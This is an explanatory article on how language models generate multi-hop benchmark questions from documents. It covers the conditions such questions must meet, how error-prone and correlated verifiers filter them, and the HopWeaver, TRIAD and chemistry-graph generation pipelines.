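# Generating Multi-Hop Benchmark Questions from Documents with Language Models, and Checking That They Are Valid

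## Multi-hop questions and how language models came to write them

A multi-hop question requires the reader to connect two or more separate facts. Researchers collect such questions into benchmarks, standard test sets with known answers, to measure how well a language model combines information from several documents. People wrote the early benchmarks by hand or assembled them from databases. Since about 2024, strong language models have taken over much of the writing. They write questions quickly and cheaply, but some of their questions are faulty.

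In an invented example, document A contains the sentence "Ingrid Moe designed the Halden footbridge", and document B contains the sentence "Ingrid Moe was born in Tromsø". The question is "Where was the designer of the Halden footbridge born?" A reader has to find the designer's name in document A and then use it to find the answer, "Tromsø", in document B.

This example illustrates most of the field's vocabulary. A hop is one step of reasoning that uses one fact, so the question has two hops. The reasoning path is the ordered chain of facts that leads from the question to the answer. The bridge entity, here Moe, is the person, place or thing that links the documents but that the question does not name. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) used the term for Thom Yorke in a question about when the singer and songwriter of Radiohead was born. The reference answer is the one the benchmark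 counts as correct, here "Tromsø". The gold evidence is the set of passages that the benchmark lists as needed, here the two sentences.

Mavi, Jangra and Jatowt (2022), in *A Survey on Multi-hop Question Answering and Generation*, point out that a hop is a move between documents in some datasets and between sections of one long document in others. Hop counts from different benchmarks are therefore not always comparable.

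The solver, the model that tries to answer the question, may be given both documents or only the question. With only the question, it answers closed-book, from what it learned in training. It may also be part of a retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system, which searches a document collection and gives the results to a language model. In the usual design, described in *MultiHop-RAG* (Tang and Yang, 2024), the system cuts the documents into chunks, turns each chunk into a vector of numbers, fetches the chunks that best match the question, and passes them to the model. Multi-hop questions are hard for this design. For example, the footbridge question resembles document A, which mentions the bridge, but document B mentions neither Halden nor a bridge, so a search on the question's wording may well miss it.

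### Bridge, comparison and intersection questions

The footbridge question is a bridge question, because the reader needs a name from the first step to begin the second. A comparison question needs the same kind of fact about two things, as in "Was Ingrid Moe born before the designer of the Moss footbridge?" or, more simply, "Which footbridge is longer?" For the simpler question, the reader can look up the two lengths in either order and then compare them. An intersection question lists several conditions and asks what satisfies them all.

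It is easy to write comparison and intersection questions that can be answered from one document. Yang and colleagues warn against the comparison question "Is Iron Maiden or AC/DC from the UK?", since a reader who has only the article on Iron Maiden can answer it. They prefer to ask whether the two bands come from the same country, which requires both articles, although a random guess between yes and no is right half the time. The intersection question "Who was born in Tromsø and designed the Halden footbridge?" mentions facts from both documents, but document A alone gives the answer because only one person designed the bridge. The condition about Tromsø would matter only if the other condition left several candidates.

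Yang and colleagues sorted 100 of their own test questions by hand and found that 42% required the reader to find a bridge entity and then answer a second question about it, 27% were comparisons and 15% were intersections. Some questions combine these forms. *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (Ho, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) asks which of two films has the director who was born first, so the reader must find two bridge entities, the directors, before comparing their birth dates.

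### From crowdworkers to GPT-4

In 2018, Yang and colleagues released HotpotQA, which became a model for later datasets. To build it, they followed hyperlinks in Wikipedia to find pairs of related articles, showed the opening paragraphs of each pair to paid online workers, and asked them to write a question that needed both. The workers also marked the sentences they had relied on. This produced 112,779 questions in varied, natural English, but each worker had to judge what "needing both" meant. In the hand-sorted sample, 6% of the questions could be answered from one paragraph, and 2% had no answer. Mavi and colleagues review later studies that found far more questions answerable from one paragraph.

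Ho and colleagues moved that judgement from the workers to a program. Their dataset, 2WikiMultiHopQA, draws on Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as triples of subject, property and object. The program joins two triples that share an entity, such as (Halden footbridge, designer, Ingrid Moe) and (Ingrid Moe, place of birth, Tromsø), and fills in a question template. Twenty-eight logical rules allow shorter wordings. For example, a father's father is a grandfather, so a question can ask for the grandfather without mentioning the father. For bridge questions, the program also checks that the first article mentions the bridge entity and does not contain the answer. Each of the 192,606 questions has a known reasoning path, but the wording is formulaic. Despite the checks, a single-hop model solved 154,878 of the questions, about 80%, and Ho and colleagues put those only in the training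 data.

*MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) built its questions from single-hop questions in existing datasets. Two questions can form a chain if the answer to one appears in the wording of the other. For example, the answer to "Who designed the Halden footbridge?" is Ingrid Moe, so "Where was Ingrid Moe born?" can follow it. Models filtered out pairs whose steps did not depend on each other, and workers then phrased each chain as a single question. The dataset has 24,814 questions of two to four hops.

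By then, small language models were already writing parts of the questions. *Unsupervised Multi-hop Question Answering by Question Generation* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that finds an entity common to two sources, has one model write a simple question about it, and replaces the entity's name with a description from the other source. A second model fills in the description's missing noun. One generated question asks for the birthdate of "the athlete that of Netherlands won the bronze medal". The questions were meant as training data, where rough grammar matters less. A model trained only on these questions reached 83% of the HotpotQA score of one trained on human-written questions.

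Grammar stopped being a problem with GPT-4. Tang and Yang extracted sentences from 609 news articles, and GPT-4 restated each as a self-contained claim and named its topic and main entity. It then wrote questions and answers based on groups of two to four claims that shared a topic or an entity. A model used this way is called a teacher model. The benchmark has 2,556 questions, including 301 that deliberately have no answer in the articles.

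Many of the other questions link their sources more loosely than the footbridge question does. Tang and Yang's example asks whether a *Fortune* article links interest rate rises to past conditions while a *Sydney Morning Herald* article links future decisions to incoming data. The question names both sources, so the solver has no hidden link to find, and the answer is "yes". Comparison and temporal questions make up 56% of the set, and their answers are typically "yes", "no", "before" or "after".

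Later pipelines don't need a news feed, hyperlinks or a database. In *HopWeaver* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the teacher model picks a bridge entity from any document in a collection and looks for a second document that adds something new about it. *Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD* (2026) presents a more recent pipeline for testing RAG systems.

### Why builders turned to teacher models

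The most obvious reason to use language models is cost, since a person has to read several texts before writing a multi-hop question. Trivedi and colleagues paid workers 25 cents for a two-hop question, 40 cents for three hops and 60 cents for four, about $11,000 in all, even though the workers only had to check and phrase chains that a program had already built. At that rate, a thousand two-hop questions cost $250. Shen and colleagues put the price of generating a thousand questions with Gemini 2.5 Flash at about $7.90, including failed attempts. They estimate that having GPT-4o grade those questions would cost another $27.72, more than three times as much as writing them.

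A second motive is that many builders want to test a system on their own documents. A high score on questions about rock bands and basketball players is weak evidence that a company's RAG system can link a contract to the right invoice, and no public dataset covers that company's files. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (2026) provides an artificial company archive of 500,000 documents, a set of 500 questions, and software that teams can adapt to their own industry. It lists "true multi-hop reasoning", in which one search result reveals what to search for next, as future work. The footbridge question requires this kind of reasoning.

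Public test sets have also become less useful. Their questions are mostly about Wikipedia content, which language models learn in training, and the questions and answers are also available online. *GRASP* (2026) describes HotpotQA as "increasingly viewed as a near-solved dataset" and reports that Google's Gemini scores surprisingly well on it without any documents, largely because it learned the facts in training.

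MuSiQue is harder to answer without documents, and *GRASP* reports that Gemini's closed-book score drops sharply on it. But MuSiQue's questions also come from Wikipedia, and models remember some of the answers. *MeMo* (2026) compares MuSiQue with a dataset on books and film scripts and one built for web research, and scores without documents are highest on MuSiQue.

Models are less likely to have seen newer source texts in training, but this advantage is temporary. Tang and Yang used articles from late September to late December 2023 because some widely used models had finished training before then. Models trained since may well have seen those articles. With a teacher model, the builder can generate new questions from fresh documents for a few dollars.

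### Four ways a drafted question can fail

Suppose a teacher model has read documents A and B and drafted the footbridge question. The draft may be fluent but useless as a test.

The question's reference answer may be wrong. If document B adds that Moe studied in Trondheim, the teacher model might record "Trondheim", and a solver that correctly answers "Tromsø" is marked wrong. Answers can also go out of date. One of Mavi and colleagues' example questions asks for the birthplace of the tennis player with the most grand slams. Their 2022 survey gives the answer as Manacor, where Rafael Nadal was born. *Multi-hop Question Answering* (Mavi, Jangra and Jatowt, 2024), a later edition of the survey, gives it as Belgrade, where Novak Djokovic was born.

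Another fault of the tennis question is that it has several valid answers. When the later edition appeared, Margaret Court, from Albury in Australia, held as many grand slam singles titles as Djokovic. The footbridge question would have the same fault if document A credited the design to Moe and a colleague, and a third document gave Bergen as the colleague's birthplace. "Tromsø" and "Bergen" would then both be right, but the benchmark would accept only one. Ho and colleagues removed many of their questions because Wikidata suggested more than one answer. A question that asks for someone's grandchild, for instance, may have several answers.

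Questions answerable from memory make a solver look more capable than it is, the opposite of the effect of wrong and ambiguous reference answers. Nobody can recall where Ingrid Moe was born, because she is invented. If the question were about the Sydney Opera House instead of the footbridge, most language models would answer "Copenhagen" without opening a document. That answer is correct, but it doesn't show that they can connect two texts. *RECON* (2026), a benchmark of memory over long case files, put all 1,604 of its questions to three models closed-book and discarded the 190 that more than one model answered correctly.

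Finally, one document may be enough to answer the question. If document B reads "Ingrid Moe, who designed the Halden footbridge, was born in Tromsø", the solver doesn't need document A. The teacher model may miss this, particularly if that sentence is in a third document that it was never given. A subtler problem occurs when document B is unchanged but is the only supplied text that mentions anyone's birthplace. The solver can then answer "Tromsø" without learning who designed the bridge. Trivedi and colleagues found this problem in a HotpotQA question about the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect*, who was best known for a satirical novel. Only one person in the supplied paragraphs was best known for a satirical novel, so the solver didn't need to identify the author.

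Such questions can meet even a formal definition. Mavi and colleagues require more than one text that together establish the answer. The altered document B and document A meet this requirement as a pair, even though B establishes "Tromsø" by itself. To exclude such a question, a benchmark builder has to show that neither document is enough alone.

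## What a valid question must satisfy, and what a filter can guarantee

Each of these four faults breaks a condition that one can state exactly. Let q be the question, a its reference answer, C its gold evidence, and D the whole collection that the solver can read or search, which includes C. For any set of texts S, let Ans(S) be the set of answers to q that S establishes, meaning those that a careful reader could defend by pointing to S and nothing else. A multi-hop question is valid if it meets four conditions:

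1. Sufficiency: Ans(C) contains a.
2. Uniqueness: Ans(D) contains a and no other answer.
3. Minimality: Ans(S) does not contain a for any proper subset S of C.
4. No closed-book answer: a solver that sees only q does not produce a.

The footbridge question meets the first three requirements if document A credits the bridge to Moe, document B gives her birthplace, and nothing else in the collection is relevant to either fact. It meets the fourth because Moe is an invented person.

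A builder can check sufficiency by reading C, but uniqueness depends on all of D. *Knowing When the Evidence Is Enough* (2026) explains that giving a solver more text never makes sufficient evidence insufficient, but can introduce a rival answer, such as the birthplace of a second designer. A verifier that sees only documents A and B therefore can't establish uniqueness, however good it is. *BMGQ* (2025), a method for generating hard search questions, requires that only one entity in the "evidence space" satisfy all of the question's constraints. A question can meet that requirement inside a company archive and still be ambiguous on the open web, so the builder also has to decide what D includes.

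Pipelines differ in how strictly they enforce minimality. The reviewer instructions in *Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD* are to reject a question if any single chunk answers it. This check is enough for two-hop questions, but it passes a three-hop question that needs only two of its three chunks. *RARE* (2026), a framework for testing retrieval, has a stricter rule that a question must need every fact used to write it. It also excludes wording that reveals the answer to a hop, as in "The founder of Microsoft, Bill Gates, was born in which year?"

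The fourth condition always depends on the solver, because a solver may recall facts that no supplied document contains. A question can therefore meet it for one model and fail it for another. The first three conditions concern what the documents establish, so the fourth is not a special case of the third, even though the empty set is also a subset of C.

Trivedi and colleagues apply a similar requirement to each hop. A strong model must fail on each single-hop part when given no text, and on any part that depends on an earlier answer when that answer is masked. In the footbridge example, the model must not be able to answer "Where was Ingrid Moe born?" from memory, or "Where was [blank] born?" from the documents.

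### Conceptual and behavioral necessity

The masked question suggests that the evidence the text requires can differ from the evidence a solver requires. *REALHOP* (Tao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) calls a piece of evidence conceptually necessary if removing it leaves no sufficient path to the answer in the remaining text. It calls the evidence behaviorally necessary for a given solver if the solver answers correctly with it and fails without it.

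Suppose the builder deletes document A. The remaining text doesn't connect Moe to the bridge, so document A is conceptually necessary. But if document B is the only text that mentions a birthplace, the solver can still answer "Tromsø" by the shortcut described earlier, so document A is not behaviorally necessary for that solver. If the builder adds a page with the birthplaces of five other engineers, the solver has to guess, and document A may become behaviorally necessary even though the question, the reference answer and the gold evidence haven't changed.

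The same gap can appear when a model answers from memory, as it could if the bridge entity were the Sydney Opera House. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) pairs each question with two versions of its context, one sufficient and one missing key information. It defines "leakage" as the rate at which a model still answers correctly with the insufficient version. Most of the 39 models tested were more likely to answer when the context was insufficient than to decline when it was sufficient.

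The incentive to take a shortcut grows with the number of hops. Trivedi and colleagues suppose that a model performs each hop correctly with probability p, and guesses the last hop correctly without the earlier ones with probability r. Following all k hops succeeds with probability at most p^k, while the shortcut succeeds with probability r regardless of k. If p is 0.9 and r is 0.7, the full path is more likely to succeed than the shortcut for two hops (0.81) but less likely for four (0.66).

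Benchmark builders want to guarantee conceptual necessity, but they can't measure it directly. *XHotpotQA* (Barati, Ghafouri and Minaei-Bidgoli, 2026) defines it using an ideal oracle that recognizes every valid chain of reasoning. Since nobody has such an oracle, the paper uses a model M instead. It gives M 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then scores each hop by subtracting M's result without that hop's evidence from its result with all the gold evidence. A score of 1 means that M needed the evidence, but a score of 0 is ambiguous because M may have been right both times or wrong both times. The Behavioral Necessity Rate avoids this ambiguity by counting only questions that M answered correctly with all the gold evidence.

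Even a clear failure after deletion is only limited evidence that the question needs the deleted text. A solver instructed to decline unsupported questions may decline one it could have guessed correctly, and a weak solver may miss a second path to the answer in the remaining text.

### The arithmetic of a filter

Builders thus have to rely on checks that make mistakes, and each check is best treated like a medical test, with one error rate for valid questions and another for invalid ones. In a hypothetical example, a teacher model drafts 1,000 questions, of which 700 are valid, and a verifier accepts 95% of the valid questions and 30% of the invalid ones. The accepted set then contains 665 valid questions and 90 invalid ones, so about 12% of it is invalid.

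The share of accepted questions that are invalid depends on the teacher as much as on the verifier. If only 400 of the 1,000 drafts were valid, the same verifier would pass 380 valid and 180 invalid questions, and 32% of the accepted set would be invalid. Drafts with more hops are more likely to be invalid, because each added fact can be faulty. If 5% of single facts are faulty and the faults are independent, about 19% of four-hop questions contain at least one faulty fact.

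*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studies verifiers that screen a solver's answers. It defines a verifier's gain as the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share that were correct before screening. This measure is also useful for a filter of this kind. In the illustration, the gain is 18 points, from 70% to 88%. A verifier that accepted everything would be right about 70% of the drafts, but its gain would be zero.

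If we add a second verifier with the same error rates and keep only the questions that both accept, the result depends on how their errors are related. If the errors are independent, the second verifier passes 30% of the 90 remaining invalid questions, or 27, along with 632 valid ones, and the invalid share falls to about 4%. If it makes exactly the same errors as the first, it passes the same 755 questions and the invalid share doesn't change.

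Real pairs of verifiers fall somewhere in between. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact relation. If two verifiers accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the rate at which both accept the same false claim is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

With both rates at 30%, this is 9% when ρ is 0 and 30% when ρ is 1. Gorbett and colleagues measured ρ for 15 open-weight models by reading verdicts from the models' internal activations. One of their two methods gave an average of 0.36 for models of the same family and 0.26 for models of different families. The table applies these values to the illustration, on the assumption that the two verifiers' wrongful rejections are correlated to the same degree.

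| Filter | Valid questions kept | Invalid questions kept | Invalid share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 700 | 300 | 30% |
| One verifier | 665 | 90 | 12% |
| Two, independent errors | 632 | 27 | 4% |
| Two, error correlation 0.26 | 640 | 43 | 6% |
| Two, error correlation 0.36 | 644 | 50 | 7% |
| Two, identical errors | 665 | 90 | 12% |

Choosing the second verifier from another family thus gains about one percentage point here. The benefit in the experiments was also small and inconsistent, and the verifiers' error rates mattered more than their family. With the same method, same-family pairs jointly accepted 9.8% of false claims, and mixed pairs accepted 8.9%. With the other method, mixed pairs did slightly worse, accepting 8.9% against 8.4% for same-family pairs.

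A builder without correct labels can't calculate ρ, but can catch some shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues give each model a claim and its opposite, only one of which is true. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error. The test misses a shared error when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

### When the teacher checks its own drafts

The easiest second check is to ask the teacher model whether its own question is sound. Suppose it mistakenly recorded "Trondheim", where Moe studied, as the reference answer. When it checks the draft, it uses the same document and has the same tendencies that produced the mistake. It is therefore likely to make errors as a verifier on the same drafts it got wrong as a writer, which is close to the case of identical errors.

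Experiments on other tasks support this. Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine benchmarks, including mathematics, logic puzzles and factual questions. Gains were smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when a model from a different family checked them. Models that were better at solving the problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family. Some of the newer models gained almost nothing from a separate self-check, perhaps because they already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the outputs of Qwen3 models.

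*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) separated self-preference from general leniency. Six models judged their own and one another's wrong answers to questions about medical images, without knowing which model wrote them. The odds of a verifier accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the answer was its own, after adjusting for how lenient each verifier was and how convincing each model's errors were.

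A model can reach the same wrong answer twice, so hiding the reference answer and having the teacher solve the question afresh does not guarantee that the answer is right. When Jin and colleagues ran an equivalent check, the model gave the same wrong answer, or one compatible with it, in 79% of cases. They used fairly small models reading images, so the figure may not hold for a frontier model reading text.

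Self-checking is more useful when the second pass differs from the first. *VeriHarness* (2026), a system for checking long tasks, lists several ways a model can improve on its own output: looking up new evidence, concentrating on one claim, or comparing conflicting answers from several attempts. Jin and colleagues got better results by having the model identify what would distinguish its answer from a rival, then look for that detail with both answers hidden. In the footbridge example, the teacher could ask which place document B links to the word "born", a narrower task than judging whether "Trondheim" is correct.

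### Unanimous votes

Some builders use a panel in place of a single verifier. Zheng, Su and colleagues (2026), in *SciLENS*, describe a strict version. SciLENS is a research agent that searches about 12 million academic records, and the voting rule selects questions for training it. For each draft, the pipeline picks four verifiers at random from a pool of twenty models. Each verifier runs its own searches and judges whether the answer is correct and whether it is unique. The pipeline keeps the question only if all four say yes to both:

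keep(q, a) = 1 if every sampled verifier m judges a both correct and unique, and 0 otherwise.

The rule tests sufficiency and uniqueness but not minimality. By searching, the verifiers can look for rival answers beyond the gold evidence. A separate step tests difficulty by requiring the model that composes a question to fail four times in a row to answer it from the basic statements alone.

With the illustration's error rates and independent errors, requiring four unanimous votes would let through only 2 or 3 of the 300 invalid drafts, so about 0.4% of the accepted drafts would be invalid. It would also discard 130 of the 700 valid ones. If each verifier accepted only 80% of valid drafts, the rule would discard 413. Such losses may be tolerable for training data, where the builder can generate more. For a benchmark, it matters which questions are discarded. Verifiers are more likely to reject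 a valid question that they can't solve, so a unanimous vote tends to favor questions that are easy for the models in the pool.

The 0.4% figure also assumes independence, which is doubtful here because the pool consists of fourteen OpenAI models and six Claude models, so about one draw in five contains only OpenAI models. Even a more varied panel may be less independent than it looks. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority verdict of 100 people. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of φ, the judges are worth k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes. The measured φ was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes, and four such judges would be worth 1.8. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent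 judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time.

Newer models won't necessarily solve this problem. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, against the 33% expected by chance. The overlap was larger between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

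### What the remaining errors do to scores

Suppose that 12% of a benchmark's questions are invalid, as in the single-verifier case, and that all of them have wrong reference answers. A perfect solver then scores 88%. A second solver answers 95% of the valid questions correctly and, because it tends to make the same errors as the teacher, gives the teacher's wrong answer to 60% of the invalid ones. It scores about 91% and ranks above the perfect solver. With 4% invalid questions, the perfect solver scores 96% and the second solver about 94%, so the perfect solver ranks first. Shortcuts and remembered answers, by contrast, inflate scores without lowering the score a perfect solver can reach.

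When some of a benchmark's labels are wrong, a model can score higher than one that is always right. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) finds that about 10.5% of the labels are wrong in a benchmark for sorting scanned documents into categories. A classifier that was always right would score about 89.5%, yet a published result reaches 98.8%, which is possible only if the model reproduces most of the wrong labels. About 35% of the test pages have a near-duplicate in the training data, which gives classifiers a way to learn the errors. A language model can make the same errors as a teacher model without any such training.

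Kim and colleagues tested this by treating one model's answers as the answer key for the others. The key inflated the scores of less accurate models, especially those from the same company as the model that wrote it, and lowered the scores of more accurate ones, which got no credit for being right where the key was wrong. *Silencer* (2025) finds that models score too high on tests they generated themselves. It traces the advantage to the style of the questions, their subject matter and, most of all, the reference answers. Having people rephrase the teacher's questions would therefore leave much of the bias in place. A builder who wants to rank models fairly has to check the reference answers independently, or leave the teacher and closely related models out of the ranking.

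## From documents to questions

Two documents picked at random from a large collection rarely share anything that a question could use to connect them, so the pipeline has to find related texts before a teacher model can write a multi-hop question. HopWeaver searches for a partner for a single document, TRIAD retrieves a group of similar passages, and other pipelines follow a path through a graph of linked facts. The choice of method affects which faults a builder can look for later and which go undetected.

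### Pairing documents through a bridge entity

Shen and colleagues run HopWeaver on a 2018 copy of English Wikipedia. The teacher model reads a random article, selects one passage and names an entity in it as the bridge. It is instructed to choose an entity that has many connections and that other documents probably discuss, but not the article's own title. For document A, on the Halden footbridge, the bridge entity would be Ingrid Moe. The teacher then writes a search query for information about Moe that isn't in document A.

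A plain search for Moe might return a second article about the footbridge, which repeats document A and adds nothing to ask about. HopWeaver therefore scores each candidate document as follows:

score = 0.87 × (similarity to the query) − 0.03 × (similarity to the source document) − 0.10 × (highest similarity to any document already on the shortlist)

The pipeline computes each similarity from the texts' vectors. The first term rewards relevance, the second penalizes documents that resemble the source, and the third keeps the shortlist varied. The pipeline adds the best-scoring document to the shortlist, rescores the rest and repeats.

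Shen and colleagues chose the weights in preliminary experiments, and the penalty for resembling the source is very weak. Suppose Moe's biography has a similarity of 0.70 to the query and 0.40 to document A, while the second footbridge article has 0.72 and 0.90. The redundant article still ranks first, with a score of 0.599 to the biography's 0.597. The penalties also made little difference in practice. With ordinary search, 70.1% of the retrieved documents led to a question that the pipeline accepted as valid, compared with 70.9% with the penalties.

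Adding a reranker, a model that re-sorts the shortlist, helped more. An off-the-shelf reranker raised the rate to 74.0%, and training it on simulated runs of the pipeline raised the rate to 75.3%. The average number of attempts needed to find a usable document fell from 1.62 without a reranker to 1.17 with the trained one. The training labels record whether the teacher managed to write linked sub-questions from a document, so the reranker learns which documents the teacher can use. Some of those documents may still lead to invalid questions.

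After a partner document is chosen, the teacher writes two sub-questions. Document A must answer the first, and the answer must be the bridge entity ("Who designed the Halden footbridge?"). The second names the bridge entity, and document B must answer it ("Where was Ingrid Moe born?"). The teacher then combines them into one question that leaves out Moe's name and has the same answer as the second sub-question, "Tromsø". If either step fails, the pipeline tries the next document on the shortlist.

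Finally, a different model, DeepSeek-R1, polishes the result. It can accept the question, adjust the wording, rewrite the question or reject it. A rewrite can also change the reference answer, and because polishing is the last step, no later check would catch a mistake made there.

In an audit with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the teacher, the pipeline rejected 37 attempts before accepting 100 bridge questions. Of these, 29 failed when the teacher tried to write the sub-questions, 4 at fusion and 4 at polishing. (The percentages printed beside these counts imply about 130 attempts, but the counts add up to 137.) Most failures come early, when the two documents don't connect, before the pipeline has used much compute. Shen and colleagues take the polisher's few rejections as a sign that the earlier steps work well, but a lenient polisher would also reject few questions, so the low count isn't enough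 to show this.

They also had model judges rate the questions before and after polishing. The table gives the results for bridge questions, with quality on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Teacher model | Judged multi-hop, before | Judged multi-hop, after | Quality, before | Quality, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.2% | 96.4% | 4.26 | 4.27 |
| QwQ-32B | 97.6% | 98.9% | 4.20 | 4.23 |
| Qwen3-14B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 4.03 | 4.09 |
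| GLM-4-9B | 84.5% | 89.8% | 3.71 | 3.87 |

The weakest teacher, GLM-4-9B, gained 5.3 percentage points from polishing and Gemini only 1.2, partly because GLM-4-9B's drafts had more to fix. But DeepSeek-R1, which did the polishing, is also a far larger model than GLM-4-9B. The experiment therefore shows what a stronger second model adds to a weak teacher's drafts, but it doesn't show that a weak teacher could polish its own. Even after polishing, GLM-4-9B's questions scored below Gemini's unpolished ones.

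Some of the published examples have weaknesses. One question describes the median arcuate ligament without naming it and asks which medical condition results when it compresses other tissue. The reference answer is "median arcuate ligament syndrome". The bridge entity is missing from the question but makes up most of the answer, so a solver that identifies the ligament from the first document can add the word "syndrome" and answer without using the second document.

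HopWeaver's formal definition of a bridge question requires that each fact in the chain appear in exactly one document and that no document in the collection link the two ends directly. However, the prompts show the model only the two chosen documents. If a third document gives the birthplace of the bridge's designer, the question violates the definition, and the pipeline does not detect it.

The procedure for comparison questions is simpler. The teacher extracts three to five attributes of an article's subject, such as a birth date or a population, and a filter removes any that are too vague to compare. The teacher then either recalls a similar entity and searches for the same attribute, or writes three searches to find a similar entity. One question was whether Franz Liszt or another Hungarian composer, Mihály Mosonyi, was born first. The pipeline rejected only 11 attempts while producing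 100 accepted comparison questions, seven of them at the filter. A second entity with the same attribute is easier to find than the other half of a chain.

### Similar passages and a shared topic

*Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD* describes a shorter process that uses the vector database already in a company's RAG system. TRIAD picks a chunk of text, retrieves the chunks most similar to it, and asks the teacher model for a topic they all share. If there is none, the teacher lists possible topics for each chunk, and the pipeline looks for one whose exact wording appears in enough of the others. If that fails too, it starts again from another chunk.

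The teacher then receives the chunks, the topic and a question type, which is comparison, intersection or composition (TRIAD's name for a bridge question). It returns a question and an answer but no sub-questions. A verifier therefore has to infer TRIAD's intermediate steps, whereas it can check HopWeaver's intermediate answer, "Ingrid Moe", against document A.

Similarity search also favors comparison questions. Document B, on Moe's life, doesn't resemble document A, so a search that starts from document A is more likely to find documents about other footbridges, which are good material for comparisons. One of TRIAD's published questions asks whether the knockout phases of two consecutive Champions League seasons both had 16 teams. A solver can answer it by reading about one season and safely guessing that the other had the same format.

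Another consequence is that the evidence is easy to find. A standard RAG setup retrieved 91% of the evidence for TRIAD's questions on the HotpotQA documents, compared with 19% for HotpotQA's own questions. *Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD* suggests that this is because the pipeline chose the passages for their similarity.

In TRIAD, a teacher model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) writes each question, and a second model (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) checks it twice. In the first check, the second model judges whether the question is clear without the source text, whether the answer is correct and unique, and whether answering requires several chunks. In the second, it receives one chunk at a time and judges whether that chunk is enough to answer the question. If the question fails either check, the teacher receives an explanation and writes a revision. If the revision also fails, the attempt ends.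 Both models belong to the Gemini family, so they may share errors in the way the previous section described.

For the HotpotQA documents, the paper reports 703 drafts, of which the first check rejected 135 and the second rejected 97. That leaves 471, but the paper reports 481 accepted questions. For the MuSiQue documents, subtracting 186 and 74 rejections from 723 drafts leaves 463, but the paper reports 478. These discrepancies change the acceptance rates only slightly, from about 67% to 68% for HotpotQA and from 64% to 66% for MuSiQue.

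The counts are less useful for judging the feedback loop. TRIAD set out to write 600 questions for each collection and counted each revision as a new draft. The draft count for the HotpotQA documents implies 103 revisions, so at most 103 questions can have failed twice, but 119 of the 600 are missing from the final set. This discrepancy makes it impossible to work out how many questions passed only after feedback.

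The published examples show that feedback can be useful but risky. One rejected draft asked about "the actress" who had received a nomination for Best Supporting Actress, a description that fits many people. The checker suggested naming Katharine Ross in the question, which would have removed the ambiguity but also the first hop. The teacher instead described her as the actress known for playing Elaine Robinson in *The Graduate*, which fits only one person and still requires the solver to identify her.

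The checker made this error because its instructions conflict with the teacher's. The teacher's instructions for composition questions forbid naming the bridge entity, while the checker's require the question to name every critical entity. A checker that follows its instructions will therefore push good bridge questions toward single-hop ones, and only the separate test of each chunk guards against this.

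In another example, the draft question was which of two animal breeds, the Romanian Raven Shepherd Dog or the Tsigai sheep, came from Asia Minor according to "the provided text". The checker flagged the mention of a text and the missing origin of the dog. Its suggested replacement, where the Tsigai originated, is a single-hop question. The teacher's revised question is which of the two is the leading breed in Moldova. This version no longer mentions a text, but it can be answered from whichever article contains that fact, without the other.

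### Paths through a graph

A graph makes the intended reasoning path explicit before anyone writes a question. Its nodes are things such as people or substances, and each edge between two nodes is one fact, so a path of two edges gives the facts for a two-hop question. Ho and colleagues drew their paths from Wikidata, but most document collections come without such a database, so a benchmark builder has to extract the graph from the text.

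Khodadad, Shiraee Kasmaee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multi-Hop Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did this for chemistry. They took the opening paragraphs of papers on ChemRxiv, a chemistry preprint server, and cut them into chunks of up to 128 words. A specialized model marked the chemical names in each chunk. GPT-4o then removed false hits and extracted the relations between the remaining substances as triples, such as (HCl, dissolves in, water). The resulting graph has 14,523 nodes and 13,419 edges. They added descriptions of the nodes from Wikipedia and PubChem, a public chemical database, but took no new edges from these sources.

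The pipeline then samples paths of one to four edges, each from a different source text. A model writes a one-hop question for each edge, and a second step chains these questions from the far end of the path back to the start. In the instructions' example, methane oxidizes to carbon dioxide, plants use carbon dioxide in photosynthesis, and photosynthesis produces oxygen. The finished question asks what oxidizes to form the substance used in the process that produces oxygen. A solver works back from oxygen through photosynthesis and carbon dioxide to the answer, "methane".

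The example has several correct answers, a fault that its source doesn't mention. Ethanol, glucose and carbon monoxide all oxidize to carbon dioxide, as does the expected answer, methane. The triple (methane, oxidizes to, carbon dioxide) shows that methane is correct without ruling out other answers. Birthplaces don't have this problem, because a person has only one, but many chemical relations do, as do many relations in business documents, such as "supplies" or "is a party to".

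Chemists rejected a tenth of the questions they reviewed in the final set, mostly because the questions had several valid answers. Ho and colleagues could look up rival answers in Wikidata and drop the affected questions, but the chemistry graph is too sparse for that, with fewer than two edges per node on average. Instead, the pipeline uses a model to check whether each one-hop question has only one valid answer, and the prompt includes only the text the question came from.

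Khodadad and colleagues also removed every question that all the tested models answered incorrectly. This removes some questions with wrong reference answers, but also any valid question that was too hard for every model. About a quarter of the remaining questions have only one hop.

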